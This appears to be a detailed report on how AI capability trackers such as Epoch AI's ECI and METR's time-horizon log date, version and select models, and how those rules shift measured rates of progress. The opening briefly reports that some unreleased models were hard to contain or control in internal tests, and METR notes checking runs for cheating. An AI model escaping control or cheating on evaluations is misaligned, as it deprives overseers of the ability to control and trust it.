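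Some accounts of unreleased models contain no scores. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had already acknowledged two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. Reports like these are good evidence that some unreleased models are more capable than the public frontier, but a tracker can't plot those models without scores.

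Outside evaluators can narrow the uncertainty a little. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days, received its scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. METR judged that the model was probably more capable than current public models but below expert level in research judgement. It also relied on a source it was not allowed to disclose. An assessment like this is more trustworthy than a company's own announcement, but it doesn't provide a data point for a trend line.

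If a model has a score, dividing its lead by the rate of progress converts that lead into time. Mythos Preview's lead of 4.5 AECI points over Opus 4.7, at 13.6 points a year, equals about four months of progress. The public waited two months, until Fable 5 was released. The wait was shorter because Anthropic already had a model of that strength and only needed to decide how to release it. These figures apply to one restricted model in spring 2026 and don't measure the lead of the internal models that Axios described in November.

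### How far open-weight models lag

Access rules affect both the overall trend and comparisons between groups of models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

The calculation goes day by day. For each day t, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and looks for the latest date τ at which the overall frontier was not significantly better than that model. The lag on that day is

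L(t) = t − τ,

and the published figure is the average over all the days. To decide what "significantly better" means, Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model has caught up with an older record holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of those refits. This is a generous standard. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the record holder's, the average lag grows from four months to six.

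Epoch AI also measured the gap in index points on each day and found an average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 8 points corresponds to about seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Adding Mythos Preview would affect these two measures differently. On Epoch AI's May data, the guess used earlier puts the model at about 160.6, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. It would have raised the frontier by 2.9 points for 16 days and by 1.3 points for the remaining 36 days of the period. Averaged over all 148 days, the gap would grow by

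(2.9 × 16 + 1.3 × 36) / 148 ≈ 0.6 points,

from 8 to about 8.6, which is well within the uncertainty.

The lag in months would probably not change. The strongest open-weight models in the data, such as Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, were level with closed models from months earlier. The matching date τ therefore falls before April 2026, and a new model that appears in April can't change it. Requiring an open-weight model to be strictly better, rather than level, adds two months to the lag, so the definition of catching up matters much more here than whether one restricted model counts.

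The lag would need a larger correction if closed models routinely reached their scores long before release. If each closed model existed internally for three months before release, published open-weight models would trail the best closed model in existence by seven months instead of four. But developers of open-weight models also have internal versions before they publish. If they also wait three months, the lag between the two groups' internal models is still four months.

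Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month lag between open-weight and closed models may be too low. The estimate leaves out unreleased models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase could mean that open-weight models fell further behind, but if closed developers now hold back more of their best models than they used to, the true increase is larger.

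### Whether to count models outsiders can't use

The main reason to exclude unreleased models is that outsiders cannot check their scores, and such checks can turn up large differences. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in how the two organisations set up the test, and did not suggest that Anthropic had misreported its result. A ten-point gap is larger than many of the leads that decide a record, and Epoch AI could find it only because the model was publicly available.

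ARC Prize gives a second reason. Its main leaderboard normally accepts commercial models only from companies whose APIs earn more than $10 million a month. A model with that many customers has to work well on many kinds of tasks, which makes it harder for a company to tune it narrowly to one benchmark. This constraint doesn't apply to an internal model. A drawback of the rule is that it can also exclude a strong model from a small company.

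People who use trend lines for early warning, however, need restricted models in the data. Mythos Preview could already break into widely used software when Anthropic announced it, and a government that followed only public models would have missed this capability in April. Companies can also use their internal models to develop the next ones, so a model can affect the pace of progress before any customer sees it.

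The argument about checking is sound, but it supports a slightly different rule from the usual requirement of public release: trackers concerned with reliability should consider who ran the test. The o3 preview was never for sale, yet ARC Prize tested it on tasks that OpenAI had not seen. Many of the scores behind the ECI come from the developers of public models, and perhaps nobody has repeated them. A tracker could therefore accept an unreleased model that an outside evaluator has measured, and treat a developer's unchecked score with caution even if the model is public.

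Unlike most results from unreleased models, proofs can be checked without access to the model. About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers can't check a benchmark score this way, because a list of correct answers doesn't show how the model got them.

The most useful dataset would include restricted and internal models, label each with its level of access and the organisation that tested it, and let readers filter by those labels. Someone choosing a product would then see Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's best model in late April 2026, and someone studying risk would see Mythos Preview. Because a model may be internal one month, open to partners the next and on public sale by summer, the dataset needs a separate date for each change in access.

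## Which date a result receives

A tracker can date a result to any change in the model's access, or to one of several events before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. The table lists eight possible dates.

| Date | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The main training run finishes | GPT-4, August 2022 |
| First internal use | The developer's own staff get the model | Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 |
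| Evaluation | Someone runs the benchmark | METR's test of Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
| Announcement | The developer makes the model or its score public | o3, 20 December 2024 |
| Paper | A technical report or journal article appears | AlphaFold 2, 15 July 2021 |
| Consumer release | The public can use the model in an app or on a website | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 |
| API release | Programmers can send the model requests from their own software | GPT-5 Pro, 6 October 2025 |
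| Entry in the tracker | The tracker publishes the result | Gemini 3 Pro at METR, 3 February 2026 |

For many recent models, the announcement, consumer release and API release fall on the same day, so any of them gives the same date. The choice of date matters a great deal when a company holds a model back or a paper takes months to appear.

GPT-4 is the best-known example of a long wait between training and release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Dating GPT-4's benchmark scores to August would be wrong because OpenAI spent part of that time improving the model. The scores are for the version released in March, and the August version might have done worse.

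A result can also become public well before its paper. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, competed in 2020 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers announced its success on 30 November 2020. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2021, 227 days later. A tracker that used paper dates would have placed the result in the wrong year, even though outside judges had already checked it.

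The date of first internal use is the most useful of these for early warning, but developers seldom disclose it. The evaluation date is a good substitute when an outside organisation ran the test, because it is the first day someone other than the developer could confirm the result.

### How a lag changes the slope

Dating lag is the time between a model having a capability and the date its result receives. Suppose the capability of the best model rises steadily at r points a year, and a model finished at time u gets the date

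d = u + L(u),

where L(u) is the lag for models finished at that time. The slope of capability against the recorded date is then

measured slope = r / (1 + L′(u)),

where L′ is the rate at which the lag grows, in years of extra lag per year. The size of the lag doesn't appear in this formula. Only its growth does.

If models improve by 14 points a year, a constant lag of six months puts the whole line 7 points too low but leaves its slope unchanged. If the lag instead grows from three months to nine over two years, L′ is 0.5/2, or 0.25, and the measured slope falls to 14/1.25 = 11.2 points a year, because the 28 points gained in two years are spread over two and a half years of recorded dates.

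| Lag over two years | L′ | Measured slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months throughout | 0 | 14.0 |
| Grows from three months to nine | 0.25 | 11.2 |
| Shrinks from nine months to three | −0.25 | 18.7 |

A shrinking lag has the larger effect because it squeezes the same 28 points into a year and a half.

The formula can also recover the true rate from a measured slope. If the measured slope is 14 and the lag grew from three months to nine, the true rate was 14 × 1.25 = 17.5. The early part of Epoch AI's data could have the opposite problem, a shrinking lag that makes the measured slope too steep. Its records for non-reasoning models begin with GPT-4, which had a lag of about seven months, and end 716 days later with GPT-4.5. If the lag had fallen to two months by then, the models would have been finished over about 868 days, and the measured slope of 6.4 points a year would correspond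 to a true rate of 5.3. The two-month figure is an assumption, and nobody outside the companies can measure the lag for most models.

Lags that vary at random also flatten a fitted line a little, even if they don't grow on average. For a straight line through all the models,

measured slope ≈ r × V(u) / (V(u) + V(L)),

where V(u) is the variance of the finishing dates and V(L) the variance of the lags. With models spread evenly over two years, lags that typically differ from their average by one month reduce the slope by about 2%, and a spread of three months reduces it by 16%. The effect on a line through records alone is harder to predict, because a large enough lag also changes which models are records. If a strong model gets a late date, a weaker one can take the record in the meantime.

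### The dates in Epoch AI's table

The "Release date" column in Epoch AI's September 2026 table could refer to several of the eight dates above. Epoch AI is no stricter in the documentation for its larger database of about 3,700 models, where it defines the publication date as the date of publication, announcement or release and gives no order of preference. If only the month is known, the database uses the 15th, which can be wrong by about two weeks. If only the year is known, it uses 1 July, which can be wrong by six months. These errors tend to cancel out over many models, but they can put two models from the same month in the wrong order.

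Four dates in the September table differ from the developers' announcements.

| Model | Date in the table | Announcement | Convention it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 17 May 2023 | 10 May 2023 | Paper (preprint copy) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 25 January 2024 | 6 November 2023 | None: the date belongs to a later version |
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 17 February 2025 | API release |
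| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 7 August 2025 | API release, one day late |

Google announced PaLM 2 at its developer conference and put the technical report on its own website the same day. The table gives the date the report appeared on the preprint server arXiv, a week later. xAI released Grok 3 to subscribers in February 2025 and to programmers, through the API, in April. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers access to GPT-5 Pro on the day it launched GPT-5, and added the Pro model to the API on 6 October.

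Epoch AI's date for GPT-4 Turbo is probably a mistake. OpenAI announced the model and opened API access on 6 November 2023. It released new versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 January 2024. Epoch AI lists the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo under 6 November, but gives the November version of GPT-4 Turbo the January date.

The API convention makes sense for organisations that run their own tests, because they usually can't test a model until it has an API. But the convention can put a model on the trend line two months after paying customers got access. These four rows stand out in the table, so they don't show how common such differences are.

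Correcting them has little or no effect on the fitted lines. PaLM 2 is far from a record on either date. GPT-4 Turbo falls 0.21 points short of the 126.19 that the original GPT-4 had already scored, so its 80-day error doesn't affect the line. GPT-5 Pro is a record, but moving it back to August changes the fitted slope for reasoning models only from 14.18 to 14.24 points a year.

Grok 3's date has the largest effect, although the model isn't a record in the table, because the date determines whether it counts as a reasoning model. To separate the two trends, Epoch AI treats every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning unless it is on a list of seven exceptions. Everything later counts as reasoning. With its April date, Grok 3 counts as a reasoning model, and its score of 139.07 is well below o1's 142.67. With its February date, it would be the best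 non-reasoning model so far, and GPT-4.5, released ten days later with a score of 137.63, would no longer be a record. The slope for non-reasoning models would rise from 6.4 to 6.7 points a year. Epoch AI could avoid this by adding Grok 3 to the list of exceptions.

Dates also change between editions of the data. An older table from Epoch AI differs from the current one in several rows:

| Model | Older table | September 2026 table | Change |
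|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 15 March 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 71 days later |
| Yi 6B | 2 November 2023 | 22 November 2023 | 20 days later |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 13 December 2023 | 64 days earlier |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 24 May 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 10 days earlier |
| Grok-3 mini | 9 April 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 76 days later |

Some dates moved earlier and others later, so Epoch AI doesn't seem to have replaced one convention with another. Google opened the API for Gemini 1.0 Pro on 13 December 2023, so the new date for that model is an improvement. The previous date for Grok-3 mini matches the day xAI released the beta version through its API, and the new date may refer to a later version. None of these models set a record, so the revisions don't change either trend line. They do affect comparisons that use all models, such as how long a small model takes to match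 an older large one.

The older table also gives o3 only one date, its release in April 2025. Epoch AI's later data is better because it has separate publication and release columns, so a reader can see that o3's two dates are 117 days apart and choose between them.

### METR's test of Mythos Preview

METR's labels are similarly ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues describe the horizontal axis of their plot as the model's release date, although they took the dates from developers' first public announcements. METR also publishes a log of when it added each model to its results page, so readers can determine the last of the eight dates.

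In 2025, METR often published results on the day a model launched. It added o3 on the day OpenAI released it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release. The log entry for GPT-5 is dated one day before the release date in Epoch AI's table. METR has taken longer to add models since November 2025.

| Model | Release date in Epoch AI's table | Added by METR | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
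| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

METR says a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR first has to set up access and choose a scaffold, and it often has to restart runs after something breaks. People then check suspicious runs for cheating. A model that isn't public takes extra work because METR has to arrange access controls and deal with an unfamiliar API.

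Reading the log as a timeline of AI progress would give a rate that is too low. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 182 days after GPT-5, but METR's entries for the two are 198 days apart. The rate of progress between them would appear 8% lower because METR took longer to log the second model.

METR tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version on 24 February 2026, and METR tested an early checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete, in March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave its partners a later version. On 8 May, METR added its result under the name "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", with an estimated 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours).

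The possible dates for this result therefore run from 24 February to 8 May, a range of 73 days. At one doubling every 4.3 months (equivalent to 14 ECI points a year), the time horizon grows by about half a doubling in that time. For this result, the measurement error matters far more than the date, because the interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress.

The model version also matters, and it has caused confusion. A statistical consultant who works on the ECI used Anthropic's scores to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR then reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The consultant's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that the prediction was for the version launched in April, while METR had tested the earlier one, but some readers took the lower figure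 to mean that the model was a smaller advance than expected.

The consultant lowered the prediction for the 80% horizon to 4.6 hours after Anthropic revised its index. That is still about 1.5 times METR's figure, or a little over half a doubling above it. Prediction error could account for some or all of the difference, but METR would have to test the April version to find out.

### Two versions on one chart

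Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives direct evidence of a gap between the two versions in cybersecurity. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI that mostly measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, and its chart plots Mythos Preview (Early) and Mythos Preview (April) separately.

The early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement came from tests of the early version, so their argument was right only for that version and not for the one Anthropic's partners received. Scores on many of the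 benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid the April version's lead.

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April and was three months ahead of the trend, so the trend would have reached its level in late July and that of the April version of Mythos Preview in early November. The two versions of Mythos Preview are therefore roughly three and a half months of ordinary progress apart, although Anthropic's staff received the first early version only six weeks before the launch. The intervals are wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller, and the cyber benchmarks may not be typical of other skills.

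A tracker with a single row for Mythos Preview could easily combine the April score with the February date, which would make the model appear about eight and a half months ahead of the cyber trend instead of seven. Combining the early score with the April date would make it appear about three and a half months ahead. A date is only correct for a particular version, so moving a result to the date of first internal use requires a score for the version in use then.

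### Sixty-one days or ninety

Mixing kinds of date matters most when two models are close together in time. The steepest slope Anthropic found for Mythos Preview on the AECI, its version of the ECI, was 67.4 points a year. That slope depends on the 61 days between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. Some early readers objected that the first date is a public release and the second is a preview for selected partners. Opus 4.6 must also have existed inside Anthropic before its release, so a fair comparison might start earlier.

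A slope of 67.4 points a year over 61 days is a gain of

67.4 × 61/365 = 11.3 points.

If the fair starting point was 29 days earlier, the same gain took 90 days, and the slope falls to

67.4 × 61/90 = 45.7 points a year.

The measured rate drops by about a third, although neither model's score changes. The simpler estimate, based on an 8.1-point gain, falls similarly, from 48 to 33 points a year.

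The dates don't match, but matching them would not necessarily lower the slope. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, so a consistent comparison has to move both dates.

| Start | End | Days | Slope for a gain of 11.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, public release | Mythos Preview, announcement | 61 | 67.4 |
| Opus 4.6, 29 days before release | Mythos Preview, announcement | 90 | 45.7 |
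| Opus 4.6, internal use 14 days before release (assumed) | Mythos Preview, internal use | 33 | 125 |
| Opus 4.6, public release | Claude Fable 5, public release | 124 | 33 |

Staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. If they had also had Opus 4.6 for 42 days before its release, the two dates of first internal use would be 61 days apart, as in Anthropic's calculation. A shorter period for Opus 4.6 would make the slope steeper, and a longer one would make it shallower. The third row also has the version problem described above, because it assigns the April score to the February version.

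The last row compares two public releases, so it best reflects what customers experienced. It uses a different model, but Fable 5 was only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, and including the extra gain would raise the slope only a little. At 33 points a year, progress is about twice as fast as Anthropic's earlier trend of 15.7. The choice of dates therefore changes the size of the apparent acceleration but doesn't eliminate it.

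The same correction matters much less over longer periods. Adding 29 days to a 61-day interval lowers the slope by 32%, while adding them to the 635 days covered by Epoch AI's reasoning records lowers it by 4%. A few inconsistent dates therefore have little effect on a trend measured over years, but they can undermine a claim that progress has sped up in the past two months.

### Several versions under one name

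Dataset maintainers have to decide whether versions that share a name count as one model or several. Mythos Preview had two versions before it was widely known. Among public models, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, and Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten weeks in 2025.

Epoch AI keeps versions separate if they have different release dates. The table below shows how much some models' scores changed between versions.

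| Model | Earlier version | ECI | Later version | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | June 2023 | 121.92 | −4.27 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | November 2024 | 129.36 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.17 | September 2024 | 132.69 | +5.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | October 2024 | 134.29 | +4.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.72 | May 2025 | 141.97 | +2.25 |

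An update can barely change a model's score or raise it as much as a new model would. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored the first by the equivalent of eight months of progress at the non-reasoning rate of 6.4 points a year. GPT-4's score fell after an update, but the 90% intervals for the two versions overlap, so the decline may not be real.

If a tracker allows only one row per name, its maintainers must choose one score and one date for that row. Claude 3 Opus, released on 29 February 2024 with an ECI of 126.51, is a convenient starting point for comparing the four possible combinations of score and date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

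| Score used | Date used | Gain since Claude 3 Opus | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | First version | 3.49 | 112 | 11.4 |
| Latest version | Latest version | 7.78 | 236 | 12.0 |
| Latest version | First version | 7.78 | 112 | 25.4 |
| First version | Latest version | 3.49 | 236 | 5.4 |

The first two rows give nearly the same rate, so either the first or the latest version works if the score and the date belong to the same version. The third row pairs the first version's date with the latest version's score, which more than doubles the rate. This mistake is easy to make because a tracker may record a model's launch date once and then update its score whenever a better one appears. The result looks plausible because the date and the score are each correct for some version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

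Using only a model's first version misses real improvements, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of more than five points. Using only the latest version leaves a gap where the first version set a record, and it can also lower an old record, as it would for GPT-4. Giving each version its own row avoids both problems but adds more points for companies that update their models often. If a trend line includes only records, the extra rows affect it only when an update sets a new record.

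A row without a version number in its name may still refer to a later version of the model. The September table has one row for Claude Instant, dated 9 August 2023. Anthropic had offered a model of that name since March, and released version 1.2 on 9 August. The row therefore seems to describe version 1.2, but a reader could take the date for the original model's launch. Similarly, METR's log for 27 June 2025 lists the added model only as "DeepSeek-V3". By then DeepSeek had released two versions under that name, 88 days and 4 ECI points apart.

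Confusing two versions of a model can affect the scores of unrelated models. The ECI's scale depends on giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic's first AECI plot gave that score to the October version instead of the June one, and that Anthropic corrected this when it released Opus 4.7.

On Epoch AI's scale, the effect of such a mistake depends on whether GPT-5, the other fixed point, also moves. If every score drops by the same 4.29 points, no slope changes. If GPT-5 stays at 150, the gap between it and the October version grows from 15.71 points to 20, and every slope becomes 27% steeper. A trend of 14 points a year would become 17.8, but the ratio between any two slopes would stay the same.

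Developers' full version names prevent most of these errors. In Epoch AI's older table, the second GPT-4o is identified as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which makes clear which model the score belongs to. However, the date in such a name may differ from the release date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's identifier contains 19 February 2025, but its listed release date is 24 February. A dataset therefore needs the full version name and separate columns for the announcement, consumer release and API release dates.

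## How much the rules change the measured rate

After scoring and dating every eligible result, a tracker still has to choose which ones to include in its trend line. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 lists well over 150 models, but its two trend lines use only 23 of them.

### Which results enter the fit

For its April 2026 report on whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways.

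| Version | What enters the fit |
|---|---|
| SOTA on release | Each model that scored strictly higher than every earlier one |
| Named releases | Mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
| Daily maximum | One value per day, the best score so far |
| Daily interpolated | One value per day, read off a straight line between one record and the next |

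Epoch AI and METR both usually use the SOTA-on-release rule. It weights every record equally, so three records in one month count as much as three spread over a year. The daily versions weight every day equally instead. The named-releases rule can include models that set no record, which reduces the effect of a single lucky score, but someone has to decide which variants count as minor.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster, because the daily maximum stays flat between records. Suppose the ability of the best model a developer could release rises steadily by 14 points a year, and a new record comes out every six months. The daily maximum then trails that ability by 3.5 points on average, and by almost 7 points just before each release. With monthly releases, the average gap is only 0.6 points. If the industry moves from six-monthly to monthly releases over two years, the daily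 maximum gains 2.9 points on top of the real 28, so the rate appears to be 15.5 points a year. Interpolating between records removes this effect.

This effect appears on a small scale in the September data for reasoning models. The first two records stood for about 100 days each, and the later ones for 44 days on average. A line fitted to the 13 records rises by 14.2 points a year, compared with 14.7 for the daily maximum and 13.9 for the interpolated values. Epoch AI published the first rate, rounded to 14. The other two rates and the recalculated slopes below are new least-squares fits to Epoch AI's published scores.

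Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each dataset, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months of data. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

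That agreement is good evidence that progress sped up on these three measures, but weaker evidence for any exact rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

### The reasoning slope, recalculated

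The table shows the 13 records behind Epoch AI's slope for reasoning models, and the records that remain if OpenAI's Pro tiers don't count.

| Date | Record, all models | ECI | Record without Pro tiers | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | o1-mini | 136.64 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | o1 | 142.67 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 |
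| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | o3 | 147.06 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | – | – |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | – | – |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | GPT-5.2 | 153.31 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | GPT-5.4 | 156.49 |
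| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | GPT-5.5 | 158.67 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 |

Without the Pro tiers, two records disappear and three go to the standard model that OpenAI released on the same day. The slope through the remaining 11 records falls to 13.2 points a year. The Pro tiers' lead over the standard models has grown, so removing them mostly lowers the recent end of the line.

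The level of the frontier changes more noticeably. On 23 April 2026, it is 158.7 without Pro tiers and 161.7 with them, a difference of about 2.6 months of progress at 14.2 points a year. The two frontiers meet again on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 takes the record under either rule. It beats the previous record by 0.8 points if Pro tiers count and by 3.8 if they don't.

Dates can have a similar effect. Dating o3 by its announcement on 20 December 2024, 117 days before its release, moves its score of 147.06 to that earlier date. Gemini 2.5 Pro then never holds the record, and the slope through the 12 remaining records is 13.1 points a year. This tests how sensitive the line is but does not correct it, because the score belongs to the released o3, which was a different model from the one announced.

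The announced version of o3 has no ECI. It scored 75.7% in its cheaper ARC-AGI-1 run, which corresponds to an ECI of about 150.8 on Epoch AI's formula for that benchmark. If that were its overall score, it would have held the record for 11 months, until Gemini 3 Pro, and the slope would be 12.2 points a year. The real effect could be much smaller, because a single benchmark is weak evidence for an overall score, especially when OpenAI had used the benchmark's public tasks in training.

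Smaller choices about what counts as a record barely change the measured rate. Epoch AI evidently keeps only the best model of each day. GPT-5.5 beat the previous record by 0.12 points but is missing from the fit because GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day. Including all five such runners-up gives a rate of 14.0 points a year. Requiring a new record to beat the previous one by at least one point removes o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, and gives 14.1.

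| Rule | Points in the fit | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's records | 13 | 14.2 |
| Same-day runners-up also count | 18 | 14.0 |
| A record must lead by at least one point | 10 | 14.1 |
| Daily maximum | One per day | 14.7 |
| Daily interpolated | One per day | 13.9 |
| No Pro tiers | 11 | 13.2 |
| o3 at its announcement date | 12 | 13.1 |
| No Pro tiers, and o3 at its announcement date | 10 | 12.1 |

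The rate in the last row is about 15% lower than the rate in the first. The combined effect of the two changes is almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, because one lowers the recent end of the line and the other raises the early end.

Random error in the scores could shift the slope by about as much. Epoch AI calculates a 90% interval for the slope by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its forecast band uses the same refits and roughly indicates that interval. Between June 2026 and January 2027, the lower edge of the band rises at 13.0 points a year and the upper edge at 16.8. In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a slope of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

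Either change alone leaves the slope just inside the range that measurement error allows, and both together take it slightly below that range. The published interval doesn't include uncertainty about the eligibility and dating rules, because all 500 refits use the same eligible models and the same dates.

### Sorting models into classes

The rule that divides models into reasoning and non-reasoning has a larger effect. In Epoch AI's September analysis, a model only has to beat earlier models in its own class to count as a record. GPT-4.5 counts as a non-reasoning record at 137.6, although o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier. Five of the ten non-reasoning records came after o1-mini, and all five scored below the best reasoning model at the time.

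With a single frontier for all models, those five drop out. Only five records are left between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-mini in September 2024, and the line through them rises by 2.3 points a year. Progress would then seem to be six times as fast after reasoning models arrived, instead of a little over twice as fast. The later slope is 14.2 points a year in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the choice of earlier records.

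| Method | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frontiers for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| One frontier, divided at o1-mini | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| One frontier from December 2021, with a fitted break in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |

The figure of 2.3 is sensitive to GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last of the five records, the rise averages 3.0 points a year on the central scores, but 7.3 if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval. Separate classes give a steadier estimate because they supply twice as many records over a longer period. They also measure something different, because the non-reasoning line continues for five months after non-reasoning models stop being the best available.

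The cut-off after GPT-4.5 is also partly a convenience. It puts Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 without a reasoning mode, in the reasoning class. Its score of 140.6 would have been a non-reasoning record, and including it raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year. Correcting the date of Grok 3, which was on the wrong side of the cut-off, had an effect about half as large.

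The bottom row of the table comes from Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which used no classes. Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible break dates and kept the best-fitting one, 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. This analysis provides fairly strong evidence that the pace changed, but weak evidence of when.

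Its eligibility rules were also looser than usual. To reach back before 2023, Epoch AI accepted some models with only three benchmark scores. It also counted unreleased models, including Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, which are the first three of the 17 records. Without them, OpenAI's InstructGPT becomes the first record, and the earlier slope falls from 8.3 to 7.8 if the break stays in the same place.

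One row in the same data seems to combine two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The row has a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024, but the score is close to the September version's score in the 2026 table, so the earlier analysis probably gave the later score to the earlier date. Moving the score to September makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record. With the break held fixed, the two slopes change only to 8.0 and 15.9, even though the error falls only a few weeks after the break, where it could easily have mattered.

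A stable ranking of models is weak evidence that the measured rate is stable. Epoch AI was confident that its looser rules had not changed the general trend, partly because the ranking hardly changed. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the price of AI services, adjusted for model quality as measured by benchmark scores. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, kept the ranking almost identical (0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it changed the distances between models, which the rate depends on, and the measured fall in prices moved by 0.49 log points a year, a large change compared with the headline fall of 0.73.

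Models can also be grouped by company. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 reflected OpenAI's acceleration. On this account, Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, and each company's pace roughly doubled once.

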